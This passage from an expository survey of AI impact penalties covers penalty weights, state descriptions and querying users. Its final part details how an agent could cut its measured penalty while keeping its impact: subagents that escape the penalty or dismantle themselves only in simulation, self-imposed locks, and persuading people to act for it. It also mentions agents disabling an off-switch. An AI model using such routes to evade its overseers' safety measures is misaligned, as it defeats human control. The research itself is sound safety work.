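Nayebi fixes the range in advance by using auxiliary goals with values between 0 and 1. The proofs require the weight on impact to exceed the weight on task reward by a factor that grows with the largest possible task reward. They don't require any particular set of goals, though Nayebi suggests the off-switch and the power supply as examples. For language models, Nayebi proposes computing the impact term from the model's internal representations, but expects agents that use tools for hours to need richer training data.

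### Lowering the weight until the agent acts

No theory fixes the weight, but a designer can do as Turner and colleagues suggest and start high, then lower the weight until the agent does something useful. During this process, the agent is more likely to be too cautious than too bold. Armstrong and Levinstein considered the same procedure in 2015 and thought it did not seem especially safe, because a designer might lower the weight a million times while the AI does nothing, and the next step might take the AI straight to dangerous behavior.

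An invented example shows that their warning follows from the formula. An AI can do nothing, carry out a safe plan that earns 0.5, or carry out a dangerous plan that earns 1 and has an impact of 15. The safe plan's impact is 2 in the first case below and 10 in the second.

| Penalty weight | Choice if the safe plan's impact is 2 | Choice if the safe plan's impact is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Nothing | Nothing |
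| 0.20 | Safe plan | Nothing |
| 0.06 | Safe plan | Dangerous plan |
| 0.03 | Dangerous plan | Dangerous plan |

In the first case, the AI chooses the safe plan at any weight between about 0.04 and 0.25, so a designer who lowers the weight in small steps will reach a weight that works. In the second, no weight makes the AI choose the safe plan, because the dangerous plan earns more per unit of impact (0.067 compared with 0.05) and so becomes worthwhile first. Lowering the weight slowly therefore depends on the penalty assigning the dangerous plan much more impact, relative to what it achieves, than the safe plan.

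Armstrong and Levinstein also thought there might be no safe range. People might report and discuss the mere fact that the AI had acted, which could affect economic policy or the future of AI research. A powerful AI could predict these effects, so even a modest plan might count as high impact.

They preferred to leave the penalty strong and exempt a particular effect that people want. In one proposal, two AIs each compute one coordinate for aiming a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each acts as if the other were switched off, in which case its own coordinate would be useless and so change almost nothing. Together, the two coordinates let the laser deflect the asteroid. This fails if either AI can see that the other is running.

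The game in Turner's thesis gives a formula for the weight. Suppose the agent has the same probability *p* of learning the true reward function at every step. Before then, it does best by maximizing

$$\bar R(s) - \frac{p}{1-p}\; \mathbb{E}_r\!\left[V_r(s') - V_r(s)\right]$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average of the candidate reward functions and $s'$ is the state that a default policy, run from the start, would have reached by then. The weight is the odds of being corrected at the next step, so a probability of 1% gives a weight of about 0.01 and a probability of 50% gives a weight of 1. It approaches zero as correction becomes less likely. (The thesis says that the weight grows without limit in this case, which reverses the formula.)

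This interpretation is useful, but it doesn't provide a weight for the penalties researchers have tested. The difference in the formula keeps its sign, so a gain for one goal can offset a loss for another. The game also assumes that the agent's actions can't affect when the correction arrives. An agent that disables its off-switch violates that assumption, so the formula can't give the weight needed to keep an agent correctable.

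### Other people's goals

Even well-chosen auxiliary goals normally measure only what the agent itself could achieve. Heitzig and Potham (2026) raise this objection to both attainable utility and reachability in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Researchers have proposed several ways to account for other people's goals.

Armstrong and Levinstein's early proposal measures how much the expected value of each of a large set of utility functions depends on whether the AI was switched on. They suggested having the AI, or another very capable one, choose a set likely to include everything people care about. The designer would exclude functions that directly reward the AI's being on or off. Unlike attainable utility, this measure covers harm in places the agent will never visit, but it requires predicting how good the whole future would be by each person's standards.

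Another method, Empathy DQN, applies the agent's own task to other people's situations by estimating how well the agent would be doing in the other person's place. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* objects that the other person may have a very different task. In the paper's gridworlds, where people are trapped in water vats, the Empathy DQN agent rescued people close to its route but did poorly when a rescue required a detour.

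The paper's own agent instead reuses the random goals from its stepwise, decrease-only penalty, so one set of value functions both protects the surroundings and prompts the agent to help. The agent needs both the penalty and the term for other people. In a world where nobody was trapped, it left about 99% of the vats intact with both, but less than 1% without the penalty. Changing the weights between 1 and 20 made little difference, except that weights of 1 were sometimes too low to stop the agent from smashing vats as a shortcut.

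Using the agent's own value functions removes the need to find out what other people want. The paper contrasts this with a method by Alamdari and colleagues, which extends the future task reward to other agents but needs access to their rewards. Relying on the agent's own value functions assumes that another person could do whatever the agent could do in the same place. This holds for two figures in a gridworld, but a robot that opens doors by radio would wrongly conclude that a person in a room without door handles was free to leave.

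Heitzig and Potham make the person's abilities part of the calculation. For each possible goal $g$, they define the capability $C_h^g(s)$ as the discounted probability that person $h$ will attain it from state $s$, given how the person and the AI are likely to act. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, had described an earlier version as a compromise between reachability and attainable utility. In the 2026 version, the person's power is

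$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

They recommend setting ζ to 2, which favors reliable outcomes. With this setting, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four equally likely outcomes in all, has $\log_2(4 \times 0.5^2) = 0$ bits, because each outcome has a probability of 0.5 once its coin is chosen.

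The AI doesn't need to know which goals people have, but the set of goals it uses must be broad enough that every state satisfies at least one. It also needs a model of how people would behave if they had each goal, including their habits, mistakes and social norms. For the robot with the radio, this model would include people's need for handles to open doors.

The measure then combines everyone's power in a way that gives most weight to those who have least:

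$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

With ξ equal to 1, two people with 3 bits each give a total of 2. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, the total is only about 0.9, although they still have 6 bits between them. An AI therefore can't easily make up for one person's loss by giving more power to someone who already has plenty.

This is an objective for the AI to maximize rather than a penalty on change, so it has no baseline and rewards the AI for improvements as well as for preventing losses. Without a baseline, the AI might interfere when people act on their options, since acting on them uses them up. The definition offers some protection by taking the AI's own behavior into account. If the AI always took the sushi away, the diner's capability to eat it would be zero, and the AI's score would reflect that loss. But the diner may have fewer options after the meal than before, and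 the objective also counts power at later times. Whether the AI would let the diner eat therefore depends on which goals the designer includes and how heavily later power counts. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves testing to a companion paper.

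## How the description of the world changes the penalty

Every deviation measure works on a description of the world, and someone or something has to choose what that description includes. Changing only the description can change the penalty for the same event.

### A vase and a lamp

In an invented example, a room contains a vase, either intact or broken, and a lamp with *k* settings. The states differ only in these two things, so there are 2*k* states. The agent can change the lamp's setting as often as it likes. It can also do permanent damage by breaking the vase or by jamming the lamp at its current setting.

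At first the agent can reach all 2*k* states. Once it has broken the vase, it can reach only the *k* states with a broken vase, so undiscounted relative reachability gives 0.5 whatever *k* is. If it jams the lamp instead, it can reach only two states, which are the current setting with the vase intact and with the vase broken. The deviation is

$$\frac{2k-2}{2k} = \frac{k-1}{k}$$

The next table adds attainable utility, with one auxiliary goal for an intact vase and one for each lamp setting. Each goal is worth 1 if the agent can attain it and 0 otherwise.

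| Lamp settings | Relative reachability: vase | Relative reachability: lamp | Attainable utility: vase | Attainable utility: lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

Every row could describe the same lamp. A lamp with a dimmer has two settings if the description records only on and off, and a hundred if it records brightness as a percentage. An agent that had to damage either the vase or the lamp would be indifferent under the first description and would break the vase under the others.

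More detail can also make a penalty smaller. Suppose the description distinguishes 99 arrangements of a broken vase's pieces on the floor, and the agent can move the pieces. The vase now has 100 possible conditions, and breaking it rules out only one of them, so the deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.01. Designers could correct this by giving the 99 arrangements little weight, but only if they know that people don't care how the pieces lie.

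Another approach is to count changed variables. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, train agents to learn skills that each change particular variables. They define a skill's side effects as the expected number of other variables that end up different from their starting values. A changed lamp counts once, however many settings it has, but if the description lists brightness and color separately, changing both counts twice. The method also needs an environment that comes with a list of variables.

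### Too much detail

A designer who doesn't know which details matter can't solve the problem by including them all. Armstrong and Levinstein explain that everything an AI does or doesn't do rearranges particles, and the differences grow with time. In a description at the level of atoms, the world is different if the US president's atoms are slightly to the left of where they would have been, even though this hardly matters. Naiff and Goel add that lifting a finger can alter the weather enough to delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born and later history changes.

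With a description this fine, the agent can never exactly reach any state it could have reached from the baseline. Relative reachability would count all those states as lost whatever the agent did, so any penalty weight high enough to deter real damage would make the agent do nothing.

This matters most when ordinary actions have such effects. Lindner and colleagues point out that a heavy penalty hardly hinders the agent's work if the world is highly sensitive only to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, but prevents nearly all work if the world is that sensitive to the agent's moving about. Better prediction makes the problem worse, because an agent with a powerful physics engine can foresee consequences that a simpler agent would miss. Limiting the agent's foresight is a poor remedy, since it needs that foresight to avoid real side effects.

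### Billions of coarse variables

Armstrong and Levinstein describe the world with billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka. Two possible worlds belong to the same cell if every variable has the same value in both (coarse-graining). The penalty is the largest difference, for any cell, between its probability if the AI starts and its probability if the AI doesn't. They group worlds because any exact world either contains the running AI or doesn't, so its probability is zero in one of the two cases. A cell can contain worlds of both kinds, so its probability can be almost the same in both cases.

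The variables don't need precise meanings. A designer could define the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange as the signal on a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire might carry only noise, but the comparison would still work. Nobody has to measure the variables either, because the AI estimates the probabilities itself. But the scheme has to stop the AI early, since an AI that already controlled the world could set every variable to any value.

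The designer also has to divide continuous variables into bands, and the width of the bands affects the penalty. Suppose that without the AI, a reservoir's water level is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 cm above a mark, and with the AI, anywhere from 50 to 150 cm above it. The table compares the largest difference with one alternative, half the sum of all the differences.

| Width of each band | Largest difference | Half the sum of the differences |
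|---|---|---|
| 200 cm | 0 | 0 |
| 50 cm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 cm | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 1 mm | 0.001 | 0.5 |

If the penalty is the largest difference, finer bands reduce it almost to zero for the same rise in the water. With exact descriptions of the world, it would be close to zero for nearly anything the AI did. Half the sum avoids this problem, but it reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the description includes a detail that always differs between the two cases, such as the positions of the atoms around the AI. The penalty then stops the agent from acting. Both formulas therefore need coarse variables.

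### Probabilities instead of single histories

Large-scale variables can be chaotic too. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because he had apricots rather than biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Comparing the two histories would show different governments. Armstrong and Levinstein think the breakfast should still count as low impact, because any number of small things could have swung such an election.

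Armstrong and Levinstein therefore compare what the AI could have predicted beforehand. If, as far as the AI can tell, Alice has a 50% chance of winning with either breakfast, the penalty for changing the winner is zero. If the AI knows the voter well enough to see that apricots raise Alice's chance to 90%, the difference is 0.4. They regard this as an advantage, since it helps separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones.

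The advantage shrinks as the AI gets better at predicting. For a perfect predictor, every probability is either 0 or 1, so comparing probabilities is the same as comparing single histories. Lindner and colleagues' proposal to average over outside disturbances solves part of this problem, but someone must then decide which disturbances to average over, even if the AI could predict them.

The standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

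$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

The divergence is infinite if anything possible under $P$ is impossible under $Q$. Let $P$ describe the world without the AI and $Q$ the world with it. The event that the AI never started is certain under $P$ and impossible under $Q$, so the penalty is infinite even for an AI that does nothing. The divergence can still be infinite if the description leaves this event out. In the reservoir example, it is infinite because levels below 50 cm never occur with the AI, and it would be infinite even if the AI had ruled out only the lowest millimeter. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest measures with an upper limit but leave open whether any of them would work.

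To avoid choosing variables altogether, they also propose measuring how hard the AI would be to detect, reasoning that a person who lived in 19th-century London and left no trace probably had little impact. An ideal observer receives randomly chosen data about the future until the evidence favors either that the AI ran or that it didn't by more than ten to one. The more data the observer needs, the lower the impact. (Their formula uses the share of data needed as the penalty itself, which would reward an AI for being easy to detect, so the sign must be reversed.) However, a harmful act can be harder to detect than a harmless one, since a secret murder may leave fewer traces than a popular recipe.

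### Large changes that don't matter

Coarse variables also have to be the right ones. Naiff and Goel consider describing the world by its large objects, such as animals, mountains and planets, but reject this because of Stuart Armstrong's example of the altered planetary orbits. All living people weigh about 400 million metric tons, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, so their deaths would hardly show in a measure of displaced mass.

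Naiff and Goel think a designer can choose features loosely. People would consider the moon's disappearance a huge impact, even if they didn't care about the moon itself, because so much else would change with it. A feature nobody values can therefore help detect a large impact. They also argue that overestimating an impact is safer than underestimating it, because it only makes the agent more cautious. That is true when the agent can choose to do nothing. But when it has to choose between a plan that changes orbits and one that harms people, exaggerating the importance of orbits makes the harmful plan look better.

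Lindner and colleagues note that an advanced AI might change even a good set of features to predict the world better, and its designers would then lose control over how detailed the description is. In the room with the vase and the lamp, an agent that had thought of the lamp as on or off might discover that the lamp has a hundred levels of brightness. The penalty for jamming it would rise from 0.5 to 0.99, though neither the lamp nor the formula had changed. Armstrong and Levinstein similarly worry that if the penalty is carelessly defined, its meaning could change when the AI changes how it processes its inputs before estimating probabilities.

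Naiff and Goel compare this to a person who loses their religious faith and comes to see private blasphemy as trivial rather than very serious. They want an agent's idea of low impact to stay close to people's idea as the agent learns. They discuss the possibility of letting a model learn about the world first and then training a separate classifier on people's ratings of impact, without altering what the model knows. A designer can also fix the description in advance, as with the encoder that summarized SafeLife images in one number, but it then stays as crude as it was at the start.

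### Actions and time steps

A stepwise penalty also depends on how the designer divides behavior into actions. But where nothing changes by itself, permanent losses add up to the same total however the behavior is divided. For example, undiscounted relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.999 when an agent breaks ten vases in one action. Breaking them one at a time gives penalties of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to the same total.

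The totals differ when one action undoes another. Suppose opening a door changes the average attainable utility by 0.5 and closing the door reverses that change. Under the absolute function, the total penalty is 1 if opening and closing the door count as two actions, and 0 if they count as one.

They can differ even more when the world keeps changing. Suppose an agent drives along a winding road for 1,000 seconds, and its penalty uses the absolute function and no inaction rollouts. A car in the ditch differs by 0.5 from a car on the road.

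- If the whole drive is one action, the baseline is a parked car. The penalty covers only the difference the trip makes, perhaps 0.1 for the car's new position.
- If each second is an action, and skipping any of them would put the car in the ditch, the penalties add up to 500.
- If each hundredth of a second is an action, skipping one barely matters, because the next can still keep the car on the road. The penalty for each action is then close to zero.

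Adding rollouts changes the result again, because on a winding road both simulated futures end in the ditch. A penalty weight that works with one time-step length may therefore fail with another. For an agent that uses software tools, the designer may not control how its work is divided into steps, since the agent can run a thousand commands separately or put them in one script.

### Does a penalty need human meanings?

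Armstrong and Krakovna's disagreement about the pedestrian and the pigeon, in the comments under Krakovna's post, was part of a wider dispute about how much a penalty has to include about what things mean to people. Koen Holtman, who had worked on measures of lost options, doubted they would capture enough of this meaning. He imagined an agent that has to drive over either one human, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. People have very particular views about how these lives compare, and he did not believe a designer could reproduce those views by adjusting a few constants in a formula for lost options.

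A calculation like the one for the vase and the lamp supports him. If the description records only whether each creature is alive, killing a person and killing a pigeon both incur a penalty of 0.5. Suppose instead that it distinguishes 1,000 things a living person might be doing and ten a living pigeon might be doing, but has only one state for each dead creature, and that the agent can bring about all of these states. Killing the person then leaves one in 1,001 states reachable, for a penalty of 0.9990. Killing one pigeon incurs a penalty of only 0.909, as Krakovna would expect. But killing three pigeons leaves one in 1,331 states reachable, for a penalty of 0.9992, so the agent would run over the person to spare three pigeons.

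Krakovna suggested that a designer could use concepts the agent had learned from observing the world to weight states or goals, such as those in which cats are alive. This would solve the pigeon problem if the weights were right. But an agent can learn to distinguish cats from pigeons without learning how much either matters, so it would still need evidence about what people value.

Holtman's reply suggests that they partly disagreed about what counts as human meaning. He thought that a simple-looking penalty for every press of a "do not like" button draws on everything the owner knows about good and bad effects. He thought the same of a rule to stay close to the present world, because the real world already contains so much information.

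Holtman also questioned Turner's view that a penalty can limit power without such information. Turner thought it should be enough that the AI doesn't gain much power for itself. Holtman thought that power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when two or more parties with conflicting goals meet, so he wanted models that include at least two players. The difference matters if an AI can leave people powerless without becoming more powerful itself, as the robot that removes every door handle does.

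Naiff and Goel agree with those who think human judgment is necessary, but they argue that impact is easier to judge than value. Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland had a high impact, though not on whether it was good. Where people disagree about impact, Naiff and Goel suggest using the highest rating anyone gives. This is cautious, but one very sensitive person could stop the agent from doing anything.

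### Asking people which features may change

An agent can also ask the user which features of the world it may change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides features into those the agent may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. The agent leaves the last group alone until the user gives permission.

In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. The other routes all require opening a door, and also either moving one of two boxes, which might contain something fragile, or taking a long way around them. Asking about every object would be tedious, so the robot first works out which answers could affect its plan. With no restrictions, it would cross the carpet. If the carpet is forbidden, its best plan is to move a box and open the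 door, so the carpet, the box and the door are all worth asking about. The robot doesn't ask about a third box and another door because they aren't part of any best plan.

If the robot can ask only one question, about a limited number of features, it picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most that a different question could have improved the result. Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 random layouts of a six-by-six grid with ten carpets. The method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. It outperformed a simpler greedy method by the widest margin when the robot could ask about only a few of many relevant carpets.

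This approach avoids the problem of the vase and the lamp, because a lamp with a hundred settings is still one feature that the agent may or may not change. It also needs no penalty weight. But the agent can't make a small forbidden change even when the benefit would be large. And it must keep unknown features at their starting values, so it has no acceptable plan if somebody else changes one of them. Finer permissions, such as letting the robot open a door if it shuts the door by the end, are possible but increase the number of questions.

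Later work reduces the burden on the user in other ways. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), Zhang and colleagues look for the fewest questions needed to find a safe plan or prove that none exists. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) lets the agent choose the most informative kind of feedback, such as a correction or a demonstration, and learn a penalty from it.

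But an agent can't ask about something that its description leaves out. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) gives the example of an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, because its model doesn't include that effect. Agents may also fail to ask when they should. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, researchers trained small language-model agents on examples of mistakes, and none of the trained versions learned to ask which contact a user meant when the name was ambiguous.

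### Descriptions from language models

Language models could fill some of these gaps because they have learned a lot about what people normally expect. In *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025), a robot's shortest plan for taking a beer from a fridge had seven steps and left the fridge open. A language model suggested closing it, which the task had not mentioned. With a small reward added for a closed fridge, the planner chose an eight-step plan that closed it. The language model supplied both the feature and the value people would want it to have, which a general penalty on change cannot do.

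Overman and Bayati base their penalty on other models' scores, so it needs no list of features, but it does not penalize anything those models fail to detect.

An agent also has to predict how its actions will change the features. A language world model predicts, in text, what the agent will see after each action. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that what the agent sees may show only part of what happened. For example, deleting a file can change the computer's state without producing informative output. A penalty based only on predicted output would miss the deletion. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes a similar failure in a physical setting, where a model loses track of an obstacle and predicts a clear path, which the planner then chooses.

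Current text-based models make serious mistakes of this kind. *False Prophets* (2026) tested them on terminal scripts, and they failed in up to 95% of cases. The scripts were designed around known causes of error, so this is not the error rate in ordinary use. In one example, a world model predicted a script's effects as if a setting pointed to the agent's workspace, as it would on many automated build systems. The setting was empty on the agent's own machine, so the script deleted system programs instead. An impact penalty calculated from the model's prediction would have counted changes to the workspace and missed the damage to the system.

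## How an agent can lower its measured penalty without lowering its impact

An impact penalty depends only on the measured deviation, so a capable agent may find ways to reduce it while changing the world as much as before. The gridworld agents could not do this, so the arguments about it are theoretical. Most concern an agent that can build another agent.

### Whose abilities the measure describes

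Relative reachability and attainable utility measure what the agent itself could do. Naiff and Goel call such measures indexical, a term from linguistics for words like "I" and "here", whose meaning depends on who is speaking. A measure built from billions of variables is not indexical, because it depends only on the state of the world.

The distinction matters only when a subagent (a second agent that the first one builds or starts) does work for the agent, because the subagent's abilities don't automatically count as the agent's.

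### A robot that stays at home

Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, shows this with a robot in a gridworld. The task gives a reward of 1 when any robot first steps onto a blue button. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 when any robot first steps onto a red button, which stands for some power the designer doesn't want the robot to gain. The robot starts eight steps from the red button, so with a discount factor of 0.95, the attainable utility of the auxiliary goal is 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.66.

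The first case uses the initial inaction baseline and penalizes only gains. Nothing in this world moves by itself, so the baseline state is always the starting state, and the results are the same for the starting-state baseline. A short corridor leads to the blue button in nine steps but passes right beside the red one. There the robot could press the red button in one step, so the attainable utility rises to 0.95 and the deviation at that step alone is 0.29. If the penalty weight is high, the robot instead takes a winding 28-step corridor that stays at least eight steps from the red button, and its discounted reward is only 0.24.

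But the parts for a second robot are lying next to it. If assembly takes five steps, the subagent walks down the short corridor and presses the blue button after 14 steps in total, for a reward of 0.49. When the subagent passes the red button, the first robot is still at home, eight steps away, so the attainable utility is still 0.66 and there is no penalty. Building the subagent is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than 19 steps.

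The penalty still restricts the subagent. The subagent must not take orders, because the first robot could then call out "go south" at the right moment and have the red button pressed almost at once, which would make its attainable utility jump. Nor may the subagent press the red button on its own, since the first robot could then collect the auxiliary reward just by waiting. The penalty therefore only prevents the button from being pressed, which is a far weaker restriction than preventing the ability to press it. In an earlier version of the example, a robot could reach the red button only by learning to teleport. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a companion post by Armstrong, explains that the penalty then allows the subagent to learn to teleport, provided it never teleports to the red button.

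Even the weaker rule can have gaps. If the auxiliary goal gives reward only when a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns, the subagent can walk straight across the button by pausing on it for one extra turn. The first robot still can't go near the button, because it could stay there for an odd number of turns.

### Why a penalty on losses holds up better

Now suppose the penalty counts only losses, the red button is 15 steps away, and the subagent has no legs unless the first robot gives up its own. Without legs, the first robot can't reach the button, so the attainable utility falls from 0.46 to 0. Sending an independent subagent to the button helps only until the subagent presses it, because the button gives its reward only once and the attainable utility then drops to 0.

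The way to avoid the penalty is to build a subagent that obeys orders. The first robot can then still order the subagent to press the red button, even if it never does. The robot keeps the ability that the penalty was meant to preserve, so the penalty works as intended in this case.

The absolute function imposes both requirements. If the first robot was eight steps from the button and has given away its legs, the subagent must be ready to press the button on command but must always take exactly eight steps to reach it. Armstrong compares this to keeping little cash in one's pocket while always carrying a bank card. In the extreme case, the first robot sits in a box inside the subagent, which has promised to obey it in circumstances that will never arise. The measured abilities stay the same while the subagent gathers power.

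Whether the escape works therefore depends on the summary function, not on the choice between states and auxiliary goals. *Subagents and impact measures*, a short summary of these results, makes this point but adds that the escape undermines the purpose of attainable utility, which was meant to limit the agent's power, more than that of relative reachability. Relative reachability was meant to keep states reachable, and they stay reachable despite the escape.

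Relative reachability can miss some of an agent's impact because, as Naiff and Goel point out, a powerful enough agent can do a great deal of damage and still keep its own options open. For example, an agent that controls ten factories can destroy a town's only factory and still be able to manufacture goods.

### A penalty of zero for doing nothing

Without inaction rollouts, the stepwise inaction baseline has a more basic problem. After building the subagent, the first robot takes the no-op at every step. The subagent is then present and active in both the actual state and the baseline state, so the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does, even if the deviation measure refers only to the world.

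Only building the subagent could incur a penalty, and careful programming can prevent that too. Armstrong's robot programs the subagent to stand still for its first two turns, so switching it on doesn't change how fast the robot could get to the red button. A more general design has the subagent watch what its builder does next. If the builder starts pursuing an auxiliary goal, the subagent dismantles itself; otherwise it acts freely. Attainable utility is calculated on the assumption that the agent pursues the auxiliary goal from the next step on, so the subagent always dismantles itself in the calculation but never in reality.

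The table gives Armstrong's results for a subagent that already exists.

| What the measure penalizes | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction, no rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in world variables | Penalty holds | Escaped |
| Losses of the agent's abilities | Penalty holds | Escaped |
| Gains in the agent's abilities | Mostly escaped | Escaped |

Inaction rollouts remove much of this advantage. They simulate the agent doing nothing after it builds the subagent, which is what it actually does, so the subagent can't behave well in the simulation and badly in reality. The penalty for building the subagent then includes whatever the measure can detect of its later behavior. In effect, the agent has replaced the stepwise baseline with an initial inaction baseline that starts when the subagent does. A penalty on losses works again, but the agent can still avoid some of a penalty on gains.

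A designer can easily lose this protection when adapting the penalty to tasks like driving, by replacing the no-op in the rollouts with a safe policy but still using the no-op to find the baseline state. The subagent could then behave well whenever its builder follows the safe policy and do anything once its builder does nothing. Using the same policy in both places prevents this, but the designer then needs a policy that is a sensible default for both.

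### Does the escape work outside a toy world?

The argument assumes that an agent can build a subagent it doesn't control, and that building it incurs little penalty. The first condition is easy to meet, since the agent can fix the subagent's program permanently before attaching the legs. The second is less certain. Armstrong has no proof that an agent could usually assemble a subagent without a penalty, and he named this as the part of his argument most open to criticism. Building uses up materials, for example, and the subagent would have to make up for the loss. But nearly any useful action incurs some penalty, so building the subagent only has to incur a smaller one than the alternatives.

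Krakovna replied to the companion post that the example depends on a poorly chosen auxiliary goal. The subagent escapes the penalty because it never does anything that the goal rewards. A designer could add goals that almost any subagent would achieve, such as reaching any state other than the one before the subagent existed. Building a subagent would then incur a penalty if rollouts are used. Armstrong answered that this requires a definition of a subagent, which he thought might be impossible. A boulder that the robot sends rolling past the red button serves the same purpose as a walking machine, and no one can say what the boulder "could have done" instead.

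Krakovna was right on that point, because her goal requires recognizing only one earlier state. But the goal gives very weak protection. An agent in the unchanged state could reach a different one in a single step, so the goal's value is 0.95 in that state and 1 after any change. The deviation is therefore at most 0.05, and even moving a chair produces that much. In a world that changes by itself, both rollouts soon contain new states and this difference disappears.

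Krakovna also identified a reason for an agent to build a subagent when the penalty uses rollouts. On a winding road, an agent with the stepwise baseline can receive a penalty each time it steers, because doing nothing would lead to a crash. If it instead builds a driver and then sits still, it is compared with inaction only once. She regarded this as a fault in rollouts that researchers needed to fix.

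Turner's response was to drop the auxiliary goals. An agent gathers power in order to do better at its own goal, he argued, so the penalty should apply to becoming better at that goal. If $R$ is the task reward, his revised penalty is

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\left(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s')] - \mathbb{E}[V_R(s'')],\; 0\right)}{V_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here $s'$ is the state after the agent's action and $s''$ is the state after a no-op. The numerator is the gain in what the agent could achieve from the next step on, and the denominator is what it would lose by pausing for one step. A subagent that cancels every gain in the first agent's ability would seem to defeat its own purpose, because that ability is the ability to do the task. In the off-switch room, under this penalty, an agent disabled the switch only at weights up to 0.125, compared with up to 1 under the earlier version without rollouts.

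Armstrong found a way around this too. The subagent is programmed to hold its builder still for one step before starting the task if it is finished on time, but to start immediately if it is finished one step late. Work on the task begins at the same moment in both cases, so at every step, building and pausing leave the agent equally able to achieve its goal, and the numerator is zero. Turner accepted that an agent might manipulate the measure by restricting itself, and later thought it somewhat more likely than not that the problem had no clean solution. His revision also no longer protects vases, because breaking one rarely makes an agent better at its own task.

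Another approach is to place requirements on the subagent itself. The conditions for a correctable agent that Nayebi uses include one on "progeny", which requires anything the agent builds to obey shutdown commands too. This would keep people in control of the subagent, but we would again have to decide whether a boulder, or a program left running on somebody else's computer, counts as progeny. Measures of what people can do, like the one Heitzig and Potham proposed in 2026, don't require that decision, because people's measured power falls when a subagent takes away their options, no matter who built the subagent. These measures do, however, require a model of how people behave.

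### Paying to be less able

The agent can also lower its penalty without a subagent, by restricting its own future actions, since these measures depend on what it could do later. If Armstrong's robot could make itself unable to turn while walking, it could take the short corridor itself, because it could no longer turn toward the red button.

Suppose a robot starts seven steps from a control panel that it does not intend to use, and its workbench is one step from the panel. The auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for pressing the panel. With a discount factor of 0.95, the goal is worth 0.70 at the start and 0.95 at the bench. The penalty weight is 1, every change counts, and the penalties are not discounted.

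Under the starting-state or initial inaction baseline, the robot receives a penalty of 0.25 for each step at the bench. A job that takes ten steps there adds a penalty of about 2.5, not counting the walk, so the robot turns it down if the reward is 2. If the robot can fit the panel with a lock that takes six steps to open, pressing the panel from the bench would again take seven steps, and the deviation would be zero. The robot would give up almost all of its 2 points of reward to get this lock, although the lock only prevents something it was never going to do.

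An agent with these preferences is dynamically inconsistent, so it gains by restricting its own later options. An ordinary reward maximizer in a fixed environment never benefits from having fewer options. An agent that does benefit can lose reward for nothing, for example by paying someone for locks that limit what it can do later.

The stepwise baseline has the same problem. It penalizes the robot 0.25 for walking toward the panel and 0.25 for walking away, but not for staying at the bench. A permanent lock adds a single penalty of 0.70, since the panel becomes useless, and afterward the robot can come and go without a penalty. The lock raises the total penalty for one round trip but lowers it for two or more. Over ten trips, the total is 0.70 instead of 5. If only gains counted, the lock would add no penalty.

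Such a restriction can be welcome, because a robot that has locked itself out of a control panel is less dangerous. But a restriction can also be narrow enough to affect only the auxiliary goals. If a robot slows down only when it heads for the panel, its measured abilities match those of a robot far from the panel, although it can still do everything else that a nearby robot can.

Redefining the state to record whether the lock is on doesn't stop the agent from fitting the lock. The penalty becomes an ordinary function of states, and the agent counts as consistent in the formal sense, but the incentive remains. An outside system that calculated the penalty as if the agent still had all its original actions would remove the incentive. However, it would have to ignore real facts, and would treat a robot with broken legs as able to walk.

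### When people do the work

Naiff and Goel observe that, instead of building a subagent, an agent could convince a human to do its bidding. The designer therefore has to decide whether the penalty should cover what people do in response to the agent.

Turner described the danger of covering it, which he called clinginess. Suppose an agent moves a vase to the left, and a person who sees it there decides to break it. If the breakage counts against the agent, the agent has a reason to control what people do around vases. Turner worked out a comparison that leaves such decisions to the person. At each step of its plan, the agent simulates stopping there, and it receives a penalty only for effects that stopping would have prevented and that really do occur in the end. (The last condition spares an agent that pushes a vase off a table and catches it.)

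An agent that isn't penalized for other people's decisions can get what it wants by influencing those decisions. Turner could see no way to distinguish, without value judgments, an agent that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one that does something harmless, after which someone breaks a vase for their own reasons.

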